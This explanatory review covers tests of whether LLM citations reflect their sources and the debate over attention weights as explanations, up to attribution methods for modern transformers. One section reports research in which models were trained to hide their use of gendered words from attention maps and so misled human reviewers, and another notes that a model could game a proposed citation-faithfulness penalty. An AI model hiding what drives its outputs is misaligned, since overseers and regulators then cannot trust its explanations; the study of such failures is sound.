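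The citation format probably contributes to the gap. Command R+ could add the doctored passage to a list, as it did with the Nixon passage, and keep its original citations. Qwen could cite only one passage, so the doctored passage had to replace its original choice. The two definitions of relevance may also matter, because a passage that the model has already judged relevant needs less help to be cited. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so nobody knows how much of the gap comes from the models themselves.

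### What a moved citation shows

When the Ledger citation moves to the cartoon, the move shows that the marker depends on where certain words appear. Both studies call this post-rationalisation, but that term also implies that the answer did not depend on a source, which the test does not establish.

In the first run, the cartoon summary did not contain Ledger's name, so the answer must have come from elsewhere, perhaps the Heath Ledger article or parametric memory. The citation marker could move in either case. If the answer came from the article, the original citation was faithful by Wallat and colleagues' definition, and only the citation in the doctored run was unfaithful. Neither study reports asking its questions without passages, which would at least have shown how often memory was enough to answer them.

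For this reason, the abstract of Khan and Bhuyan's paper repeats the mistake behind the 57%. It states that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on Wikipedia-based questions, but they measured how often citations moved when they planted words elsewhere. About one in seven moved on only two of the three Wikipedia datasets. On the third, QAMPARI, one in eleven did.

A citation that stays the same after the planting isn't necessarily faithful either. The Heath Ledger article also shares many words with the model's sentence. A program that only counted shared words might well keep citing the article, because the four words planted at the end of another passage may not outweigh that overlap. The planting test may therefore miss many citations that depend entirely on wording.

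Another objection is that the doctored passage now contains something relevant. "Heath Ledger plays the", at the end of a text about the Joker, almost states who plays the Joker, though not in which film. The model was told to answer only from the passages, so the new citation could be a result of following those instructions. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this reading but have not checked by hand how often it applies.

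The objection is weaker when only a name appears in an unrelated text. "Carl Weathers" in the middle of a Nixon speech is not evidence about *Rocky*. The objection is also weaker when the model is allowed only one citation, because citing the cartoon then means not citing an article that states the whole claim. It is strongest against the 57%, where the host passage was already relevant and the model could cite it alongside the others.

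Wallat and colleagues tested the objection by taking the cases in which Command R+ had cited a doctored passage and asking each question again with only that passage in the input. The model produced the original statement in 18 of 116 cases with unrelated passages (16%), 57 of 273 with relevant but uncited passages (21%), and 40 of 290 with passages cited for another statement (14%). When they supplied only the passages that the model had originally cited, the counts were 35 (30%), 111 (41%) and 115 (40%), respectively.

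The researchers had expected the model to reproduce its statement almost never from the doctored passages and much more often from the passages it had originally cited. They conclude that most doctored passages do not contain the claim, which seems right. But in up to a fifth of cases, the planted words may have given the model enough to answer from, or at least a hint that helped it recall the answer. The model's wording is also unstable, since it usually failed to reproduce the same statement even from the passages it had originally cited.

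Wallat and colleagues note that the method also assumes the inserted text does not change how the model arrives at its answer. No test from the outside can remove this assumption. If the model copied "Heath Ledger plays the" from passage 4 on the second run, the new citation correctly identifies where those words came from. Khan and Bhuyan also pasted the words at the end of a passage every time, so a bias toward text in that position could explain part of the effect.

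A citation that follows copied wording can still be evidence of the source, because a model that relies on a passage often borrows its wording, and the marker will then tend to land on the right passage. Khan and Bhuyan therefore go too far when they conclude that if a marker moves, the original citation "was never evidence of where the answer came from". Abbas and colleagues included the same Qwen model in their experiment with false values. When the model adopted a false value and gave a citation, the cited passage contained that value 96.5% of the time.

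Word matching also works fairly well for finding support, as long as the answer stays close to its source. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) compared a standard word-overlap ranking with the best of several language models on 1,375 questions about scientific papers. In the half of the cases with the most shared wording, both ranked the supporting passage first 88.6% of the time. In the other half, word overlap did so 49% of the time and the language model 64%. Word overlap also cannot distinguish a passage that supports a claim from one that contradicts it, because both use the same vocabulary.

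A marker of this kind gives no warning when the model answers from memory. In one of Abbas and colleagues' examples, the edited passages date the beginning of the Seljuk Empire to 1866. The model wrote 1037, the true date, but still cited two of the passages. On their standard setting, 8.2% of this model's classifiable claims came from memory in this sense. The figure is similar to the planting rates for the same model, but the two tests detect different things, so a model could do badly on one and well on the other. Replacing a value detects answers that did not follow the passages, whatever the model cites, while the planting test detects citations that follow wording, regardless of where the answer came from.

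Khan and Bhuyan propose using the planting test as a penalty during training, so that a model loses reward whenever its citation moves to the planted words. This is practical because the test takes little compute and needs no second model as a judge. But a model could avoid the penalty by learning to ignore stray fragments at the end of a passage. It could still answer from memory and cite whichever intact passage agreed with its answer.

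## What did the dispute over attention as explanation settle?

Attention weights come from the computation itself, which could make them safer evidence than citations. Several groups tested this idea in 2019. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that attention weights largely fail to explain why a model made a prediction. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that Jain and Wallace's experiments did not justify such a general claim. Researchers still cite the exchange when they discuss attention maps, although it concerned models much simpler than today's.

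### One attention layer over a recurrent encoder

Most of these models sorted a text into one of two classes, such as positive and negative film reviews. They worked in three steps:

1. An encoder turned each word into a list of numbers, called its hidden state. The encoder was usually a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word and carries information along as it goes. This one read the text both forwards and backwards.
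2. A single attention layer gave each hidden state a weight.
3. The model took the weighted average of the hidden states, and a final layer turned that average into a probability.

For two classes, the last two steps come down to one line:

p = σ(α₁z₁ + α₂z₂ + … + α_T z_T)

Here α_t is the attention weight at word t, z_t is the score that the final layer would give to that word's hidden state alone, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1.

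Each text had one attention map, which fed directly into the output, so researchers did not have to choose among heads or layers. The encoder caused the difficulty because, as in the 2014 translation model, its hidden state at each word also contained information about the surrounding words.

### What Jain and Wallace required of an explanation

Jain and Wallace named two properties that attention weights should have if they explain predictions. The weights should correlate with other measures of how much each word matters. Changing the weights should also change the prediction, because otherwise the new weights would explain it just as well as the original ones.

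Jain and Wallace give the example of a film review that contains the phrase "what a waste of time". The model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and the attention map suggested that "waste" was largely responsible. They then found another set of weights that emphasised "was" instead and still produced an output of 0.01.

To test the first property, they compared attention with two measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change at the word while the attention weights stay fixed. The leave-one-out effect is the change in the output after deleting the word.

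They measured the agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair. It is 1 if the rankings order every pair of words the same way and 0 if they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on. The table gives averages for four of their datasets. Where an entry is a range, it spans the averages for different classes.

| Dataset | Attention and gradient, recurrent encoder | Attention and leave-one-out, recurrent encoder | Attention and gradient, averaging encoder |
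|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups (hockey or baseball) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes (hospital discharge summaries) | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| CNN (questions about news articles) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

With the recurrent encoder, every average correlation in the study was below 0.5. A correlation of 0.37 means that the two rankings agree on a little over two thirds of the pairs, while random rankings would agree on about half. The "averaging" encoder processes each word separately, so no information passes between words before the attention layer. Its correlations with the gradient ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. Part of this increase is arithmetic, because when words do not mix and the attention weights stay fixed, a word's influence on the output is multiplied by its own weight.

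Long texts contain many unimportant words, which are ranked in more or less random order, and this can lower τ. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this but pointed out that such noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out effects. Those two measures agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention on all but one dataset.

To test the second property, they kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the attention weights. They first shuffled the weights among the words 100 times and took the median change in the output, which was 0.006 for the "waste of time" review. In many texts the output barely changed even though one word had originally received a large share of the attention.

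"Attention is not Explanation" then searched for "adversarial" attention weights, which differed as much as possible from the original ones but changed a text classifier's output by no more than 0.01. It measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for sets that put all their weight on different words. For many texts, it found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to that maximum.

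Diabetes was an exception. A few words in a discharge summary are near-certain signs of the diagnosis, and moving attention away from them changed the model's positive predictions. Jain and Wallace treated this as a special case, but it shows that the result depended on the data as well as the attention mechanism.

In "Attention is not Explanation", Jain and Wallace conceded that gradients and leave-one-out effects are not ground truth, that nobody can say exactly how strongly attention should correlate with them, and that a trained attention layer might never produce their adversarial weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter built much of their reply on this last point.

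### Removing the items with the most attention

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested whether attention identifies the important inputs to the attention layer, whatever those inputs contain. This is a weaker claim than that attention identifies the important words. In trained classifiers with five or ten classes, they set selected attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the model chose a different class.

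The main model's final attention layer weighs whole sentences. The table compares removing the highest-weighted sentence with removing another sentence at random, and gives the results as percentages of all test texts.

| Dataset | Only removing the top sentence changed the decision | Neither removal changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 8.7 | 89.6 |
| IMDb | 12.2 | 84.2 |
| Amazon reviews | 7.6 | 87.1 |
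| Yelp reviews | 8.9 | 87.7 |

In the remaining 1.7% to 5.3% of texts, removing the random sentence changed the decision, whether or not removing the top one did too. The top sentence mattered more often than a random one, so the highest weight carries some information. But in most texts, removing the top sentence did not change the decision. Serrano and Smith suggest that the relevant information is often spread across a document, so that any of several sentences is enough to recognise, for example, a question about sport. They still found the numbers surprising, because these models typically weigh ten sentences or fewer.

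Removing one item at a time can't show how important a group is, so they also removed items cumulatively, starting with the highest attention weight, until the decision changed. If attention ranked the items well, few removals would be enough. They compared this order with a random one and with one based on gradients, which here measure how much a small change in each attention weight affects the decision.

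The attention order needed fewer removals than the random order but often more than the gradient order. In ten of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals for more than half of the texts. In all 16, the texts on which the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered those on which the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. These results show that the attention order often misses a smaller set, though the gradient order may not find the smallest possible one either.

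The encoder again made a large difference. In models that weighed individual words after a recurrent encoder, Serrano and Smith often had to remove a large share of the words before the decision changed. They had to remove fewer when the encoder mixed each word only with its near neighbours, and fewer still when there was no encoder. Without an encoder, ordering the words by attention worked about as well as ordering them by gradient, or better.

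### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter called Jain and Wallace's correlation results convincing but criticized their use of shuffled and adversarial weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that attention does not work independently of the rest of a model. Training adjusts the attention layer together with the encoder and the final layer, so each comes to rely on the others. Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the layer that computes them and searched for new weights separately for each text. They had not shown that any single trained model would produce the new weights.

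Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention provides "an" explanation, not "the" explanation, so finding a second attention map that gives the same prediction does not make the first one wrong. Such alternatives are easy to find in a two-class model. Suppose a text has three words whose hidden states score 3, 1 and 2. Attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give a total of 2, and so do weights of 0, 0 and 1. The prediction is identical, although the two maps put weight on entirely different words. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, which allows far more such combinations.

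They proposed four tests of their own, using six of the original two-class datasets.

In "Attention is not not Explanation", Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether models needed learned attention weights by training the same model with every weight fixed at the same value. If the model does just as well, it doesn't need learned weights for that dataset. They compared F1 scores, which combine the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right, on a scale from 0 to 1. Fixing the weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706 on Diabetes, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News and from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups. They concluded that the two news datasets could not show whether attention explains a model's predictions, and dropped them.

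That point about the experiment is fair, but it does little to help someone reading a heat map. A news classifier produces attention weights even when it doesn't need them, and the map looks the same either way.

Training starts from random numbers set by a seed, so two runs on the same data can end with different attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their seed. On SST, a collection of single sentences from film reviews, the weights were similar from run to run. On the Diabetes dataset, they varied a great deal for patients without the diagnosis, so the very different adversarial weights found for those patients are less remarkable.

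"Attention is not not Explanation" reports an experiment in which complete models were trained to match the original model's predictions while keeping their attention weights as far from the original ones as possible. Each of these models, called an adversary, had to work for every text in a dataset. On IMDb, an adversary with an average divergence of 0.405 from the original weights had an F1 score of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original. On SST, the weights could be pushed apart almost without limit without worsening the match in predictions.

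So even properly trained models can have different attention maps and make nearly the same predictions. But for a given change in the predictions, the maps differed less than they did with Jain and Wallace's method. In one IMDb example, their method moved all of the attention to a single arbitrary word, while the trained adversary spread it over several.

The last test replaced the recurrent encoder with a simple network that sees each word in isolation and receives ready-made attention weights. If the weights mark informative words, they should help the network classify text. The table gives its F1 scores.

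| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original model's weights were not arbitrary, since they worked better than the ones the simple network learned for itself. The adversary's weights were much worse on three datasets. On Anemia, where the task is to tell chronic from acute cases, they did as well as the original weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to the large share of positive cases and to a few highly indicative words that an adversary can hardly avoid. The adversary's weights were also closer to the original ones on this dataset than on the others.

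This test shows that ordinary training tends to put attention on predictive words, but it does not show whether a particular model relied on the words it weighted most. With the settings used for the table, the IMDb adversary had an F1 score of 0.905, as good as the original model, although its attention weights were nearly as far from the original ones as possible. The adversary evidently had the information it needed, but its attention weights did not direct a word-by-word network to that information.

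### Why other weights gave the same prediction

*Staying True to Your Word* (Tutek and Šnajder, 2020) traced the output's insensitivity to changes in the attention weights back to the hidden states. In the formula above, the model uses those weights to average the scores z₁ to z_T. If the scores are roughly equal, every set of weights gives roughly the same average, because the weights add up to 1.

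They found something close to this in the standard recurrent models. They passed each hidden state through the final layer by itself and recorded the resulting probability, where 0.5 is neutral. The average was 0.887 on AG News and 0.712 on SST. In one SST sentence they plotted, the hidden states for most words gave nearly the same probability as the whole sentence, even for words with no obvious bearing on the prediction. The encoder had already spread the information behind the prediction across the hidden states before the attention layer weighted them.

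Jain and Wallace's second test therefore measures whether a prediction depends on the attention weights, not whether it depends on the highlighted words. Suppose the encoder copies the effect of "waste" to every position. Deleting "waste" from the review might then reverse the prediction, while shuffling the attention weights would leave it unchanged. An unchanged prediction after shuffling is a reason to distrust the attention map, but it isn't evidence that the highlighted word was unimportant.

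Tutek and Šnajder also tried to repair the problem by adding a penalty during training that kept each hidden state close to the representation of its own word. On SST the F1 score hardly changed, from 84.2 to 83.5 on a scale of 100, but shuffling the attention weights lowered the score by 18.0 points, compared with 5.0 before. On IMDb the drop grew from 13.4 to 43.3 points. The predictions thus depended much more on how attention was distributed. Tutek and Šnajder warn that this does not make the maps foolproof, and they had no data on which words people would consider decisive.

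Their figures for the standard models also qualify the claim that shuffling hardly matters. Shuffling lowered the score by only 3.9 points on AG News but by 22.4 on Anemia. On Diabetes, any replacement of the learned weights reduced the F1 score to 0, whereas Wiegreffe and Pinter's model, trained with equal weights throughout, reached 0.706 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The contrast supports their argument that a model learns to work with its own attention layer, and that replacing the weights afterwards tests something else.

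### Models trained to hide what they use

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained adversarial models to produce attention maps unlike another model's. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019), Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues trained models to put little attention on particular words while still using them. They worried that a company could show regulators an attention map as proof that its hiring software ignores gender.

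One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians on the basis of short biographies. Pruthi and colleagues selected the data so that gender was a useful clue. When they removed the gendered words, a recurrent model's accuracy fell from 96.4% to 93.3%. They then trained a model on the full text with an added penalty:

penalty = −λ log(1 − m)

Here m is the total attention on words such as "she" and "Mr.", and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when these words receive no attention and grows without limit as m approaches 1. With λ at 0.1, the attention on gendered words fell from 50.3% to 0.08%, and accuracy stayed at 96.4%. The model could not have reached that accuracy without those words, so it must still have been using them.

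The method also worked on BERT, an early transformer with many attention heads, even when Pruthi and colleagues penalised the head that gave the forbidden words the most attention. It failed for simpler models on one task, in which every word of a film review was forbidden and the only other text was an unrelated sentence. The recurrent model's accuracy on that task fell from 76.9% to 60.6%.

The models got around the penalty in two ways. First, a recurrent encoder can move information from a pronoun to its neighbours before it reaches the attention layer. In a task that required identifying a person's gender from pronouns, the recurrent model still classified over 99% of the texts correctly with the attention on the pronouns forced to exactly zero after training, while a model without an encoder fell to about 50%. The model without an encoder had used the second way, which was to make the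 numbers representing the pronouns much larger. A weight of 0.01 on numbers 50 times as large contributes as much to the average as a weight of 0.5 on the original numbers.

Pruthi and colleagues tested whether the maps would fool people by showing three graduate students 50 biographies with highlighted words and asking whether gender had influenced each prediction. The students suspected gender in 66% of cases with the ordinary attention maps and in none with the manipulated maps, though both models relied on gender. They rated the manipulated maps 2.67 out of 4 for capturing what drove the predictions, not far below the 3.00 they gave the ordinary ones. Maps from an adversary trained by Wiegreffe and Pinter's method also hid the gendered words but scored only 1.00, because they put most of the attention on a single uninformative word.

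Three students are a small sample, and nobody would expect a model to give low attention to pronouns it uses unless it was trained to. In the unmanipulated model, gendered words made up 6.5% of the text and received half of the attention, so the map showed the bias quite well. But a low weight cannot rule out that a model used a word, particularly when the person presenting the map also controlled the training.

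### Where the two sides differed over a word

By the end of 2019, the two sides disagreed little about the measurements. Both accepted that, with a recurrent encoder, attention agreed poorly with gradients and leave-one-out effects. Wiegreffe and Pinter had confirmed that trained models can make nearly the same predictions with different attention maps, but had also shown that Jain and Wallace's method exaggerated how different those maps could be. Nobody had shown that the learned weights were random, and the work of Serrano and Smith and of Wiegreffe and Pinter suggested they were not.

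Much of the remaining disagreement was about what counts as an explanation. Jain and Wallace wanted explanations to be faithful, while Wiegreffe and Pinter noted that other researchers also call a plausible account an explanation. If plausibility is enough, a second attention map does not count against the first, and the way to evaluate a map is to ask people whether they find it plausible, which Jain and Wallace had not done.

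Wiegreffe and Pinter largely accepted the requirement for the stricter sense of explanation. They wrote that attention analysis doesn't let us understand a model that can produce several very different attention maps for the same prediction. They also advised caution to anyone hoping to find "one true, faithful interpretation" in attention weights. So someone who wants to know which inputs a model used gets similar advice from both papers, despite their opposing titles.

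One substantive disagreement was over whether changing the attention weights of a trained model is a fair test. Pruthi and colleagues agreed with Wiegreffe and Pinter that it is not, because nobody would ever see weights that the model does not itself produce. *Is Attention Explanation?*, a review of the debate by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), reports that some later authors went further and called such manipulation meaningless. That seems too strong. As Tutek and Šnajder's analysis makes clear, the test does show how much the final layer's output depends on the weights, but it cannot by itself determine which words mattered.

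### What later work changed

Both sides had accepted the correlation results, but later work raised an objection to using them as evidence against attention. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) explains that Neely and colleagues (2021) compared a range of methods for scoring the importance of words and found little agreement among them. Treating disagreement with another method as a failure of attention assumes that the other method is close to right. This objection has less force against leave-one-out effects if the question is whether the output depends on a word, because deleting the word and observing the output is a direct, though incomplete, way to measure that dependence.

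The task also mattered. Vashishth and colleagues (2019), as reported by Bibal and colleagues, argued that attention in single-text classification works like a simple gate and should not be read as an explanation. When a model had to relate two texts or generate a translation, altering the learned weights did far more damage, and the weights matched other measures of importance better. Results on Jain and Wallace's CNN questions agree only in part with this finding. Wiegreffe and Pinter noted that shuffling the weights disturbed those answers considerably, but the weights' correlation with leave-one-out effects was only 0.16.

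The type of attention layer also matters. Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, measured how much information the hidden states carried about the model's output, on most of the same datasets. With a recurrent encoder and the "additive" form of attention that Bahdanau and colleagues had used for translation, states with higher weights tended to be more informative, though this ranking did not hold where the weights were close together. The result supports using attention as a guide to hidden states, but a heat map highlights the input words, which the encoder has already transformed into those states.

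Bibal and colleagues concluded that researchers had no agreed way to evaluate faithfulness, and that most papers in the debate relied on one or two tasks and models that their authors chose. AIhub's *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), a plain-language summary of Wiegreffe and Pinter's work, similarly advises against drawing one conclusion about all models and encourages researchers to test attention on their own task.

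*Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) follows that advice. It describes a model that predicts which statutes apply to a court case and gives each sentence of the case an attention score. The paper adopts the view that attention is "an" explanation, but it also removes the highest-scoring sentences and checks how the predictions change. The attention scores suggest which sentences to test, and removing those sentences provides the evidence that they mattered.

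According to *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026), the question remains contested, and the earlier studies mostly tested classifiers rather than models that generate text.

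## Do attention weights say more in today's transformer models?

The classifiers in the 2019 dispute had one attention layer, and its output fed directly into the decision. Today's language models stack many layers. The Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters has 28 layers of 24 heads, so it computes 672 attention maps for every token it generates. It selects each token from a vocabulary of about 128,000. The correlations and adversarial weights measured in 2019 are therefore a poor guide to how well any of these maps matches the inputs the model uses.

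Researchers now have two better approaches. They can calculate how much each position adds to a head's output, because that output is a simple sum. They can also remove text from the input and find out which heads' weights predict the effect.

### Weight times value

For each position, a head computes an attention weight and a value vector, which is the list of numbers that the head can pass on from that position. Its output at position i is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight:

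oᵢ = αᵢ₁v₁ + αᵢ₂v₂ + … + αᵢᵢvᵢ

An attention map shows the weights α but not the value vectors v that they multiply. Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.9 and the word "Berlin" a weight of 0.1. If the first token's value vector has a length of 0.05, it contributes 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 to the head's output. If the vector for "Berlin" has a length of 2, it contributes 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The first token would look nine times as important as "Berlin" on the heat map, although "Berlin" contributes more than four times as much.

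Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of the weighted value vector instead of the weight alone, and tested this on BERT with 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier work had found that many heads put most of their weight on the marker that separates two paragraphs, yet changing that weight hardly affected BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the marker added little because its value vectors were short, and shortest where its weights were highest (a rank correlation of −0.69). For ordinary words the correlation was close to zero, at −0.06, so measuring vector length matters most for markers and punctuation. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) describes the opposite case, where tokens with little attention have very long value vectors.

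Value vectors also have directions, so they can reinforce or cancel one another. *Contribution Weights* takes this into account by measuring how far each weighted vector points the same way as the output:

cᵢⱼ = αᵢⱼ × (|vⱼ| / |oᵢ|) × cos θ

The bars stand for length, and θ is the angle between the value vector and the output. The contributions add up to 1, but some can be negative. If the two vectors in the example point in exactly opposite directions, the output has a length of 0.2 − 0.045 = 0.155. "Berlin" then contributes 1.29 and the first token contributes −0.29.

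In Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, attention weights alone explained 45% of the variation in the contributions of tokens after the first, and weights and directions together explained 83%. For the first token, the weights explained only 8%. The experimenters also erased the value vectors of the highest-ranked tokens in four models. Predictions worsened more when the ranking used contribution than when it used attention, regardless of the share of tokens erased. Contribution is therefore the better measure of which tokens affect predictions, but it covers only a token's share of one layer's output, and the model performs many more steps before it produces an answer.

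### Attention sinks

The first token in the example is an attention sink, a position that receives much attention but carries little content. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who surveyed more than 200 studies in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, stress that a token with a high weight is a sink only if the attention it receives is out of proportion to what it contributes. They report that in Llama and other widely used models, the first token often gets the highest weight in 98% of heads.

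Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 0.3 of its attention on average. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, 99% of heads passed this threshold on ordinary text and 91% passed it on random strings of tokens. Since most heads give the first token this much attention even when the text is meaningless, the weight can hardly be a sign that the token matters to an answer.

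A common explanation for attention sinks is that a head's weights have to add up to 1, so the weight must go somewhere even when no token is relevant. A token with a short value vector is a harmless place for it. Gu and colleagues found evidence for this when they trained models of up to 1 billion parameters with a form of attention whose weights need not add up to 1, and no sinks appeared.

Leaving the sink out of a heat map and rescaling the other weights can also mislead. If the sink has 0.9 of the weight and a word in document 1 has 0.05, rescaling makes that word look responsible for half of what the head did.

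*Contribution Weights* presents evidence that sinks suppress other signals, although until recently most researchers described them as passive. In Llama 3.1, the value vectors of tokens other than the first tended to point in similar directions (an average cosine of about 0.2), and the first token's vector tended to point away from them (about −0.2). Many tiny weights on irrelevant words could therefore add up to a noticeable contribution in that shared direction, which the sink would offset.

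In a simplified case with all vectors on one line, the signals from the first token and the others can almost cancel. If the first token's vector is −0.1, the average of the others is 1, and the first token has a weight of 0.9, the output is 0.9 × (−0.1) + 0.1 × 1 = 0.01. With all the weight on the first token, the output would be −0.1, which is further from zero. The experimenters saw the same pattern in the model, where a head's output was smallest when the sink had most of the attention but not all of it.

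They also shrank the first token's value vector step by step, and the model's predictions got steadily worse. A purely passive sink would not have this effect. But removing any constant signal that a model was trained with might worsen its predictions, so this result alone does not establish suppression. The more specific evidence is that without the sink's vector, the weak outputs of heads all moved into the direction shared by ordinary tokens. If the suppression account is right, a high weight on the first token can mean that a head is actively keeping other words out of the result.

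### From one head to the answer

Even a correct account of one head covers only a small part of the computation. At each layer, a position's numbers change roughly as follows:

new state = old state + attention output + feed-forward output

The old state passes through unchanged along the residual path. The feed-forward part processes each position separately. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* cites work by Meng and colleagues that located factual associations in GPT models mainly in the feed-forward layers. So when a model names Germany's capital, some heads may attend to document 1 while the feed-forward layers supply "Berlin" from parametric memory. The attention map would look the same whether or not the answer depended on document 1.

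Mixing of information between positions caused much of the difficulty in interpreting attention weights in 2019. Today's transformers repeat this mixing at every layer, which can carry content from one document into another. If document 2 comes after document 1, its positions can pick up content from document 1, and a head that attends only to document 2 can then pass that content on.

Attention is nonetheless the only way information moves between positions, so a source could not affect the answer if every head at every later position gave it a weight of exactly zero. But standard attention never produces exact zeros, and the "Berlin" example shows that a source with a small weight can still pass on a lot of information.

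### Heads that fetch information from the text

Heads in different layers can also attend to different words. In a German-to-English translation model that Kobayashi and colleagues examined, the model took the English word "a" as input at one step and produced "student". Heads in the earlier layers attended to "ein", the German for "a", while heads in the later layers attended to "Schüler", the German for "student". Someone who used the earlier heads' weights to find the source of "student" would wrongly pick "ein".

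Wu and colleagues identified attention heads that copy words from a long input into the answer, and called them retrieval heads. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) describes how they scored each head. They hid a short passage containing the answer in a long text and measured the share of answer tokens for which the head's highest weight fell on that same token in the passage. Heads found this way do not always carry over to other subject areas. Which heads are found also depends on the definition used. *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) looked for heads that control how much attention the model as a whole gives to relevant text, and in a small Llama model only 5 of the top 20 were also among the top 20 retrieval heads.

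A copying score misses heads that help produce an answer without attending to its words. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) illustrate this in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* with a model that must answer "Yuki" from a passage about the Eiffel Tower. One head gives "Eiffel Tower" a weight of 0.30 but adds nothing to the model's score for "Yuki", while another gives it only 0.08 but raises that score by 1.3. They therefore ranked heads by how much each one's output from the relevant passage raised the correct answer's score.

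To test the ranking, they disabled the top 50 heads in Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and asked it questions that share few words with the passage containing the answer. A score for overlap with the correct answer fell from 0.401 to 0. Disabling 50 heads chosen by the copying score lowered it only to 0.292. Without its top 50 heads, the model could still recall facts from training and do arithmetic. Reading from the input and recalling facts from training seem to rely on partly separate components, at least in the models they tested.

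Value vectors explain only part of this success. Gema and colleagues also ranked heads by attention alone, but still compared the relevant passage with the rest of the text, as in their own method. Disabling the top-ranked heads lowered the measure to 0.148, so about half of the gain over the copying score came from the comparison. Their own ranking did clearly better than the attention-only ranking on three of six models and about equally well on two. On the sixth, the attention-only ranking did better once they disabled 20 or more heads.

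Disabling heads can also give misleading results. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review studies in which most of BERT's 144 heads mattered little when researchers removed them one at a time. If two heads do the same work, removing either one changes little, so both look unimportant.

### Learning which heads to count

An attention score for a whole source has to combine hundreds of heads, and the usual method is to average them. This worked well for some models in the *ContextCite* experiments and badly for others. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, let the data decide how much each head should count. In their method, Attribution with Attention, or AT2, the score of a source s is

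score(s) = θ₁A₁(s) + θ₂A₂(s) + … + θ_H A_H(s)

A_h(s) is the total attention weight that head h gives to the tokens of source s, averaged over the tokens of the answer. H is the number of heads in the whole model, and θ_h is the coefficient for head h, which is the same for every question.

The coefficients come from ablations:

1. Take an example with its sources and the answer that the model gave.
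2. Remove each source with a probability of one half, and record how probable the same answer is now.
3. Repeat this 32 times for each of 2,000 examples, which takes 64,000 runs of the model.
4. Choose the coefficients whose scores best predict the recorded changes.

After that, scoring a new answer requires no ablations. In one example, the model is asked for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. It answers 21 yards and lists three distances: 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 attends to those three numbers in the text, while heads in layers 6 and 25 attend to words with no visible connection to the answer. Plain averaging counts all of these heads equally.

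Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on summaries and question answering with Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and the smaller Phi-3.5-mini. They measured how much removing the five highest-scoring sources lowered the answer's probability, and how well the scores predicted the effects of removing sources at random. AT2 consistently beat both plain averaging and gradients. It performed about as well as methods that run at least 32 ablations for every new answer, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where plain averaging did poorly. Scoring took less than half as long as one run of the model.

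Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, applied the same method to models that reason about images. Across four models, the average correlation between predicted and actual removal effects was 0.70 to 0.72 with learned coefficients and 0.40 to 0.41 with plain averaging. Random scores reached a surprisingly high 0.30 or so, probably because any positive scores add up to more when more of the image remains. Plain averaging was therefore only about 0.1 better than chance.

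The coefficients may not suit every task. AT2 did about as well after training on general instructions as after training on the task itself. But when Kang and colleagues trained on mathematics problems, the correlation was 0.72 on mathematics and 0.54 on documents. Training on a mixture of tasks removed most of this drop.

AT2 scores are also relative. Training rewards scores that rise and fall with the measured effects, whatever their absolute size. If an answer came entirely from parametric memory, AT2 would still rank some source first. One would have to remove that source to find out whether the answer depended on it at all.

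### Tracing an output to a planted text

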